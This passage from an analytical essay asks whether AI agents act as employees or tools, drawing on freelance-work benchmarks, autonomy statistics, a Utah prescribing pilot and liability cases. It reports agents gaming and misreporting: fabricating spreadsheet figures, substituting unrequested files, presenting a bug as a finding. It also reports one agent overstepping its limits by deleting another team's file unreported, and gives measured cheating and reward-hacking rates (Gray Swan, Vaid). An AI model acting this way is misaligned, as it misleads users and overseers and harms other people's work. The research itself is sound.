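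Copying also spreads mistakes. If one clerk misreads a policy clause, the error affects some of that clerk's fifty weekly claims. If fifty offices each run the same model on 1,000 claims a week and the clause matters in 1% of them, the misreading affects 500 claims a week. A second copy asked to check the work may well make the same mistake. A human department has some protection because its members learned the job in different places.

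The central mind in Patel's firm resembles an executive, but the copies it sends out are highly specialised, so the firm fits neither the employee picture nor the tool picture. He expects the copies to differ mainly in complex skills and tacit knowledge, and to share most facts, because facts take so little storage. He points out that even a 7-billion-parameter model stores more knowledge about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has.

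He also argues that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem among its workers, since none would pursue interests other than the firm's. He expects the problem to grow instead between the AI management, which knows everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who know almost nothing. The claim about workers seems too optimistic, because a copy with no career or salary to protect can still do something other than what its employer wants, as agents already do in ordinary office work.

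### The same job, done by people and by agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and agents doing 16 realistic tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, for 48 human recordings, and ran four agent set-ups on every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with two different models. Software then grouped the clicks, keystrokes and commands into steps such as "clean the data" or "make the slides".

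At this level, people and agents shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order, but they carried out those steps very differently. People opened Excel, PowerPoint or a design program and looked at the result as they went. Agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, including for logos and slides. When Wang and colleagues compared the finer steps, the agents matched people who wrote code 34.9% of the time and people who did not 7.1% of the time.

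On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time than the freelancers. The freelancers charged $24.79 a task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower, and some of their failures would be alarming in an employee. One agent could not read the amounts on photographed bills, which is easy for a person, so it put plausible invented numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with the company reports the user had supplied, so it used different files it found on the web.

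Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this behaviour by rewarding agents for finished output without checking how they produced it. If so, this is a small example of Soares's second claim, because the agent got around an obstacle to produce a file that looked finished rather than one with correct figures. Nothing suggests that the agent kept this aim after the task, so the case is also consistent with Drexler's view.

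People sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two of the three people who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, presumably because past clients had wanted that, while all the agents designed for laptops only. Task descriptions rarely include this kind of experience, and an agent that starts each job with no memory of earlier ones can't draw on it.

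The agents in the study used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the success rates are out of date. Their trouble with scanned bills may be too. The difference in method could last longer, because writing code suits a language model better than moving a mouse. It also affects how well people and agents can work together. When Manus got stuck finding the files for a data analysis, a person found them and Manus did the rest. The pair finished 68.7% faster than the person alone.

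The freelancers' own use of AI supports the same conclusion. About a quarter of their recordings involved AI tools. Those who handed over a single step kept most of their usual way of working and were 24.3% faster than people who used no AI. Those who handed over the whole task spent their time reviewing and debugging, and were 17.7% slower. The freelancers chose their own methods, and those who handed over everything may have been less skilled to begin with, so the comparison does not prove that full delegation slowed them down. It does suggest that these agents were better suited to single steps than to whole tasks, let alone an employee's whole job.

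## What AI agents complete without help

In the comparison by Wang, Shao and colleagues, agents from 2025 worked much faster than freelancers but failed far more often. Agents also fail often in a larger test of freelance work, though they are improving quickly. In July 2026 the best agent completed about one project in six at least as well as the professional a client had paid to do it.

### The Remote Labor Index

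The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI introduced this test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The test consists of 240 real projects by freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web development. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and the median price was $200 and the mean $632.60.

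An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed in 94.4% of cases, but agreement was easier to reach because almost every early project failed.

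| Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cowork scaffold | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026. Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5 instead of 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could judge only 218 of its 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% corresponds to 35 passes out of 218, and would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. A rate of 15.8% fits 38 passes out of 240, so Fable 5 probably passed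 three of those 22.

Fable 5 passed so few projects that the 95% range for its pass rate on similar projects is about 12 to 21%, accounting only for chance. Fable 5 is the newest model on the leaderboard, so the index does not yet cover the stronger models of autumn 2026.

Completing a project on the index also doesn't show that an AI can do a whole job. The index leaves out work that requires direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear. In every project it includes, someone had already worked out what the client wanted and written it down. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar ones in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that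 AI can do a whole digital profession.

### Why projects fail

Many of the first agents' failures were crude. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, including drawings and 3D models that looked like a child's work. In 35.7% the work was incomplete, with missing files or a video that stopped too early. Files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format in 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. These shares overlap because a project could fail in several ways. Most of the successes involved creating sound effects, logos or advertising images, separating vocals from music, writing reports or retrieving data.

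The newer agents' faults are harder to see. One client wanted a new model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier agents' versions, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety displayed three examples of Fable 5's work and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished.

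### What scaffolds and budgets contributed

The 2026 agents also had larger budgets and better tools. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The later tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding scaffolds, to which the testers added a tool for looking at a screen, clicking and typing. They worked on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs for design, video, audio and documents.

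The Center for AI Safety had noticed that agents overrated their own work, so it also added a second agent as a critic. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and reported problems, and the first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results, but the Center doesn't say by how much. The rise from 4.17% for Opus 4.6 to 8.33% for Opus 4.8 therefore reflects both a better model and a better set-up. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same scaffold, so most of the difference between those two probably comes from the model. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but mainly because each token cost more.

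At these success rates, having an agent attempt every project is poor value. If each project used the full $150, Fable 5 would cost about $950 per acceptable result (150/0.158), compared with the freelancers' average price of $632.60. The actual cost is lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but this calculation excludes the expense of identifying the acceptable results, which turned out to be difficult.

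The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, and adjusted it until its pass rate matched theirs on older models. On newer models its pass rate was far too high. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when humans had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. Even if the judge passed every acceptable project, about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed were unacceptable. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can be used to track progress.

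The Center attributes the judge's errors to the same weakness that limits the workers. To catch the false bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project in the right program and inspect the shapes, but current agents are bad at operating such programs. The calculation of approval costs assumed that a final check catches mistakes, but for much of this work only a person with the relevant skill can make that check.

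### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Researchers at Epoch AI ran a stricter test on tasks they do regularly, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. They graded the agents' output by hand against the standard they expect of their own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November round with six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

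An agent can average 82% without passing a single task because the score is the share of grading points its output meets, while a pass requires meeting all of them, as an employee's work must. Suppose a task has ten points and the agent has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all ten is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%, and its chance of passing none of five such tasks is about 48%. If its chance of meeting each point is 65%, it passes a task 1.3% of the time.

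In practice, agents earn the easy grading points and miss the hard ones. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A report like that can earn most of the grading points and still mislead a reader who trusts it.

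In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart with too much information. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which helps explain why an AI critic is a limited safeguard.

Agents passed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents learn to do, the test will always make agents look unable to replace anyone. It is still good evidence about the tasks that remain, though the work of one small research organisation is not typical of office work.

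Other tests also have a gap between the average score and the share of tasks finished, but its size varies. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks whose outcomes a program or person can verify. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 77.4% but passed 45.9% of the tasks. If the passed tasks earned full marks, the failed ones averaged about 58%.

Clark, in *Import AI 464*, describes a similar gap on OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 computer tasks that involve several programs or websites. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI has since reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is comparable with the 20.6% only if it also excludes partial credit.

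An agent that nearly finishes a task can save an employer a lot of time or none. If it prices a roof correctly but forgets to attach the quote, a clerk can fix the file in a minute. If it prices the wrong roof, the clerk has to discover the mistake and then do the whole job.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

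To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and records their times. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum user tdko noted that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These two values give k ≈ 0.8, so the curve predicts success on about 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours. Extending the curve to shorter tasks gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This figure is only an illustration, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% horizons accurately and does not publish them. But an insurer that can tolerate one failed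 payment in a hundred should care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

Horizons have since grown much longer. In December 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes. METR had earlier found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised estimates of January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

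METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the latest models. When METR (2026) released its enlarged set of tasks, it acknowledged that few were too hard for the newest models. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR measured the 16-hour horizon, equal to two working days, mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates from different starting points, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. In a field where the horizon was 100 times shorter, it would be about ten minutes.

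METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with full instructions and results that a program can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the whole result rather than using an automatic score. The human times come from people who were new to each project. An employee who knows the code would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon may be less than a day of that employee's work.

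The Center for AI Safety tried to apply time horizons to the Remote Labor Index and found that they did not fit, because agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken freelancers a long time as on short ones. Agents still can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, success fell sharply as tasks got longer. Both findings can be true because longer tasks give agents more chances to make mistakes within one kind of work, but in a mixture of many kinds, the kind of work affects success more than the length of the task does.

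### Cheating to appear finished

An agent may also hand in work that only looks complete. The security company Gray Swan tests for this by measuring how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

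Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below come from the tracker and from Faisal's account of it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
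| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom is too large for chance to explain, and it shows that agents do not inevitably cheat at a high rate. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

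A low cheating rate does not guarantee good work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least but scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Failures without cheating are still easier to manage, because people can see that a file is unfinished. Cheating can also distort measurements, so METR has people review suspicious runs before it calculates a time horizon.

How often an agent cheats also depends on its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A firm that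 uses an AI reviewer with a team of agents should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as send the work back.

### A weak general worker or a collection of skills

Based on these tests, the table sorts tasks roughly by how much human help they need. Some entries will move up as models improve.

| What happens | Examples |
|---|---|
| Agents usually finish | Basic charts; short, self-contained programming tasks with automatic tests |
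| Agents often finish, but someone must check | Longer programs; data analysis; logos and sound effects; reports based on material that the agent can find |
| Agents usually fail | Transcribing music; testing a real-time game by playing it; professional 3D design; planning and interpreting a new experiment |

AI agents' results don't look much like those of a weak general worker, such as a trainee, who would find the same tasks hard as an expert does and would fail more of them. On the Remote Labor Index, how long a task takes a professional doesn't predict whether an agent will succeed. Even in METR's narrower field, when GPT-5 was run six times on each task of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on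 only one task in 64. So the 50% success rate in a time horizon mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and much less how often it succeeds at each. Running the agent again therefore helps with only some of the failures.

A collection of separate skills fits these results better, but it does not explain why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, or why Fable 5 improved on earlier agents in ring design, animation and floor plans at once. Agents also fail in a similar way across fields. Those that deliver half a video, fake an architectural picture or mistake their own research error for a discovery cannot reliably tell whether their work is good. On OSWorld 2.0, agents had most trouble when they had to find information that was not on the screen, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting facts or adapt to changed requirements, all of which can come up in a disputed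 insurance claim.

AI agents are probably best described as having very uneven skills and, across all of them, a weakness in judging results. This makes it hard to assign work to an agent the way a manager would to a trainee. The manager of a claims office can start a trainee on easy claims and add harder ones, because both have a similar idea of what is hard. With an agent, the manager has to test each kind of claim separately, because an agent that has settled a hundred complicated storm claims may still fail on a simple one with a handwritten receipt.

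## How much autonomy firms and regulators allow

A manager who has to test an agent on each kind of claim must also decide how much the agent may do alone on each kind. The largest public record of such decisions is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic uses a model to sort samples of anonymised conversations into five patterns, grouped as automation or augmentation.

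In automation, the user delegates a task. Anthropic calls a conversation "directive" if the user takes the result with little discussion, for example after asking for a letter explaining why a policy excludes a garage. If the user then asks for a more casual tone, the conversation becomes a "feedback loop", which still counts as automation. In augmentation, the user works with the model by asking it to explain something, improving a draft with it over several rounds, or having it check the user's own work. A feedback loop and several rounds on a draft are hard to tell apart, so small changes in the shares of automation and augmentation mean little.

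### What the automation figures measure

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) found that 77% of business use through Claude's programming interface (API) was automation, compared with about 50% in the chat product. An API lets a firm's own software send requests to the model, so usually nobody is there to discuss the answer.

By this measure, an office can be almost fully automated even if people make every decision. In the claims office with four narrow systems, software would send each email, claim and photograph to a model and receive the result without discussion. Nearly all of these exchanges would count as automation, although two directors decide what to pay.

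In the chat product, automation briefly overtook augmentation and then fell behind again, as Anthropic (2026) reported in January. Some conversations fit neither category.

| Date of the chat data | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The August peak in automation may be partly due to a change in the model used to classify conversations. When Anthropic reran the August data with the older model used for the previous batch, automation was 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the later fall. Directive conversations had still risen significantly since January. Anthropic also suggests that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, encouraged people to work with Claude for longer on one task.

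The marketing news site PPC Land reports that augmentation reached 53% in February 2026. It also reports a sharp fall in automation in the API data, which it attributes to a shift in how workflows are classified. Anthropic (2026) found that coding was still moving from the chat product to more automated API workflows. This move can lower the automated share of chat even if nobody delegates less. If 50 of 100 chat conversations are automated and ten of the automated ones move to the API, the automated share of chat drops to 40 out of 90, or 44%.

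For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic also rated how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Ratings were lowest for calculations, translations and answers to questions, and highest for apps, websites, games and presentations. Anthropic gives "Translate this document" as an example of a directive request, so translation is often fully automated even though it leaves Claude very little to decide.

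Delegating one short task is very different from employing an agent. A person who wants a translation notices the need for it, finds the document, chooses the language and decides what to do with the result. An AI employee would do most of that itself and remember the client's preferred terms for next time. Even a firm that automates a thousand translations a day may therefore be using AI only as a tool.

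In the same June report, how much people delegated depended strongly on the product. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in the company's chat and office products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat and office products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

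A better model explains only part of this gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Claude Sonnet. The product may not cause all of the remaining gap, because people who already want to hand over a whole task may choose Claude Code to do so.

People also stayed more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the top third of occupations by wage had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the bottom third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. Anthropic suggests this looks more like AI adding to people's work than replacing it, at least if people remain involved in the most valuable tasks.

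All of these figures describe one company's customers. In the survey that accompanied the June report, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Programmers can test much of a model's output within minutes, so they can safely delegate more than a claims adjuster can.

### How long agents run before someone steps in

A more direct measure of autonomy is how long an agent works between one human message and the next, which Anthropic calls a turn. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed over several months, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space. But the longest turns have grown much longer. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. This growth was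 smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom and also interrupt it more. New users let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it hundreds of times do so in more than 40%. New users interrupt it in 5% of turns, and the experienced group in about 9%.

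These two trends are consistent. Someone who approves every action can refuse the next one, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and stop it when it goes wrong. If a turn contains 20 actions, the first person makes 20 decisions, while the second gives the instruction and steps in about once every eleven turns.

Anthropic (2025) reported in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* that Claude Code, as used by its own staff, typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about ten six months earlier. The company also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. They handed over tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and mostly kept for themselves design decisions and anything that depended on knowing the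 organisation.

One engineer compared this growing trust to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute, even when it suggested a different way. Karnofsky also used Google Maps as his model of a tool that leaves the decision to a person. The engineer still drives, but no longer considers other routes. In the same way, people at a firm may stop considering alternatives to what an AI suggests, even if they formally make every decision.

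Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. One employee can have several agents running at once, so this ratio doesn't mean that agents run for days unattended. Agents also stop often, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person.

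Anthropic's staff build the product they use, so they are probably an extreme case, but coding agents have spread well beyond the company. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic notes that the share of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also measures the time between human inputs and links it to records of finished work on GitHub. Jellyfish is a separate company, but its agent data also come from Claude Code, so they can't show how much freedom firms give agents made by other developers.

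### What 58 companies did with it

For *Working with AI* (Anthropic, November 2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 American companies that use Claude. They held 66 interviews, at firms ranging from hedge funds and law firms to trucking companies (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026). The researchers chose the firms for variety, so the results don't give reliable percentages for the whole economy.

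In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026), two thirds of companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two companies described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from firms that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Many firms also cut back on contractors, especially abroad. Contractors who lose work this way lose income but don't count as layoffs, so the small number of layoffs understates how much paid work disappeared.

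Neely gives two examples of reduced hiring. One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. That agent is a bounded service for one repeated task. Another company decided it did not need junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Those executives are using a tool, since they still ask the questions and act on the answers. Neither company has anything like an AI employee, so a fall in hiring is poor evidence that person-like agents have arrived.

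The study is also relevant to Aschenbrenner's prediction that firms will prefer "drop-in" AI workers because they can adopt them without changing their procedures. So far, the firms that did change their procedures have gained the most. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech article on the study, reports that of the almost 300 uses of AI studied, the ones that brought gains were those that forced someone to reorganise the work, while tools that fitted into existing routines without disruption mostly achieved almost nothing.

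Some companies gave one person a whole workflow. Others moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing the code that agents now write so quickly. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, AI saves more time when the steps that suit it are next to each other, and reorganising a workflow can put them there. Aschenbrenner could reply that today's systems are the weaker kind he expected to need such changes, and that no true drop-in worker exists yet.

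These interviews may be unreliable because Anthropic was asking its own customers about a product they had chosen to buy, and a manager can only guess how many people the firm would have hired without it. Data from other sources are more mixed. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the payments company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, in which those that spent the most on AI were adding staff.

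Growing firms tend to spend more on everything, including AI and people, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the hiring. The hiring is also compatible with the interviews, because a firm can add 50 people when it would otherwise have added 80. S&P Global asked businesses worldwide how AI investment would affect their employment over the next year. The share expecting a gain minus the share expecting a loss was −2 points overall and +3 points among small firms. None of these sources yet suggests that AI is replacing whole workforces.

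### A prescription in three stages

Regulators set some of the limits on autonomy. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal repeats a doctor's earlier decision.

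Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. This rules out isotretinoin pills, for example, which work on severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. Within that list, the system gains autonomy in stages.

| Patients | What the doctor does | What the system can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | Recommend |
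| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Prescribe, with later correction |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Prescribe, mostly without review |

In the first stage, the system is a tool AI. It becomes an agent at patient 101, although the software may be the same. This change may save the doctor little time, because reviewing a decision afterwards takes about as long as reviewing it before. The patient no longer has to wait, but a mistake can now reach the patient before the doctor sees it. The doctor saves the most time after patient 500.

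A doctor may not see a system's rare mistakes in only 500 patients. If the system made a serious mistake once in every hundred prescriptions, the doctor would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients. If it made one in every thousand, the chance would be about 10% among the first 100 and 39% among all 500. Even a perfect record over 500 patients would only rule out, with 95% confidence, mistake rates above about 0.6%, assuming the doctor recognises every mistake. That may be good enough for a skin cream, but it would be far too little evidence for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

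The weekly sample has to catch anything that changes later, such as a software update that makes the system worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, the doctor checks 20, and an update makes 1% of prescriptions wrong. Each weekly sample has an 18% chance of including a wrong prescription. On average, the doctor would take five and a half weeks to find one, and by then the system would have written about eleven wrong prescriptions. A developer could shorten this delay by going back to full review after every update.

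The pilot favours specialised services over person-like agents because the state approved one condition and one list of treatments, and a doctor can check performance on those in a few hundred cases. An AI doctor that treated everything would need a similar trial for each kind of decision. States give human doctors much broader licences, partly because someone who has passed medical exams and worked in a hospital can usually be trusted with related problems. AI agents have such uneven skills that a good record on acne would be much weaker evidence of competence with eczema than it would be for a human doctor.

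### A rule that the task comes second

Developers can also build limits into the model itself. Bengio's Scientist AI would be an extreme case, with no goals at all. Microsoft published a milder version in September 2026, a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task that it could complete only by working around the rules.

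Under a rule like this, the agent in the test by Wang, Shao and colleagues should have left cells empty and explained why when it couldn't read the bills, instead of making up amounts. In a claims office, an agent that could not confirm a roofer's identity would not make the payment, even if the deadline passed.

Under a strict ranking of this kind, no task is valuable enough to outweigh human control. If control were only one consideration among several, an agent trained to finish tasks might come to treat many tasks as valuable enough to outweigh it. The drawback of a strict ranking is that the agent will sometimes stop when its manager would have wanted it to continue. Someone also has to write rules clear enough for the model to distinguish a forbidden workaround from ordinary resourcefulness, such as phoning a supplier who doesn't answer email.

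Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows how well its models would follow it. The Next Web reported that in October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

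### Who answers for the decision

The law already limits autonomy in many jobs because someone has to be legally responsible for the result, and an AI system can't be. It has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, so when it makes a mistake, a court looks for a person or company to hold liable.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare for bereaved travellers after his trip. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The ruling did not stop firms from using chatbots without human approval, but it meant that they would pay for the chatbots' mistakes.

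Professional licensing limits autonomy further by making a named individual responsible for the work. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers may use almost any tool to prepare a brief, but a lawyer who signs it must make sure it is accurate. Similar duties apply to engineers who approve a bridge design and auditors who sign a company's accounts. AI can do most of the work in these fields and still legally be a tool. It can't be the engineer of record, for example, even if a firm includes it on the organisation chart.

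A professional's signature doesn't guarantee that they checked a document carefully. If AI prepares 200 documents a day for one professional, an eight-hour day leaves 2.4 minutes for each, and the signer takes the blame for mistakes they had no time to find. Licensing bodies could limit how many documents one person may approve, which would preserve real control but give up much of the saving. Utah instead chose to let an AI system prescribe without a doctor's approval once it has a track record.

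### The pressure to loosen the limits

Firms that keep a person in the loop have higher costs than firms that don't, so Gwern expects them to be outcompeted. Whether that happens depends largely on who pays for mistakes.

Suppose that two insurers use the same AI to settle claims. The first has a director, who earns $60 an hour, spend three minutes approving each payment, which costs $3 a claim. The second pays without approval and so makes one more serious mistake per thousand claims. Each of these mistakes costs a family $5,000, which averages $5 a claim. If the second insurer has to compensate every family in full, it spends $2 more per claim than the first and will probably start requiring approval. If half of the families never notice or never complain, it pays only $2.50 a claim, 50 cents less than the first. The two insurers' costs are equal when the second has to pay for 60% of the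 harm it causes.

Liability works well when victims can see the mistake and prove it, but badly when the mistake stays hidden, as a wrongly rejected claim often does, or when the damage is so large that the firm goes bankrupt before paying for it. In those cases, a cautious firm needs a rule that also binds its competitors. Such rules apply only within a state's borders, and a state that allows more autonomy may attract companies that want to sell autonomous systems, which gives other states a reason to loosen their own rules.

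Developers face similar pressure. Customers compare models by how many tasks they finish, and a model that stops whenever the rules are unclear will finish fewer. Microsoft's ranking could therefore reduce its sales, unless buyers have learned to value a model that fails honestly.

Even a firm that pays for all of its AI's mistakes might drop human approval if the AI improved. If skipping approval caused only one additional mistake in every 2,000 claims, the expected harm would fall to $2.50 a claim, less than the $3 cost of the director's approval, and the cautious insurer would save money by letting the AI pay claims on its own. Liability alone would then no longer keep a person in that decision, but a licensing rule would do so until lawmakers changed it, however good the AI became.

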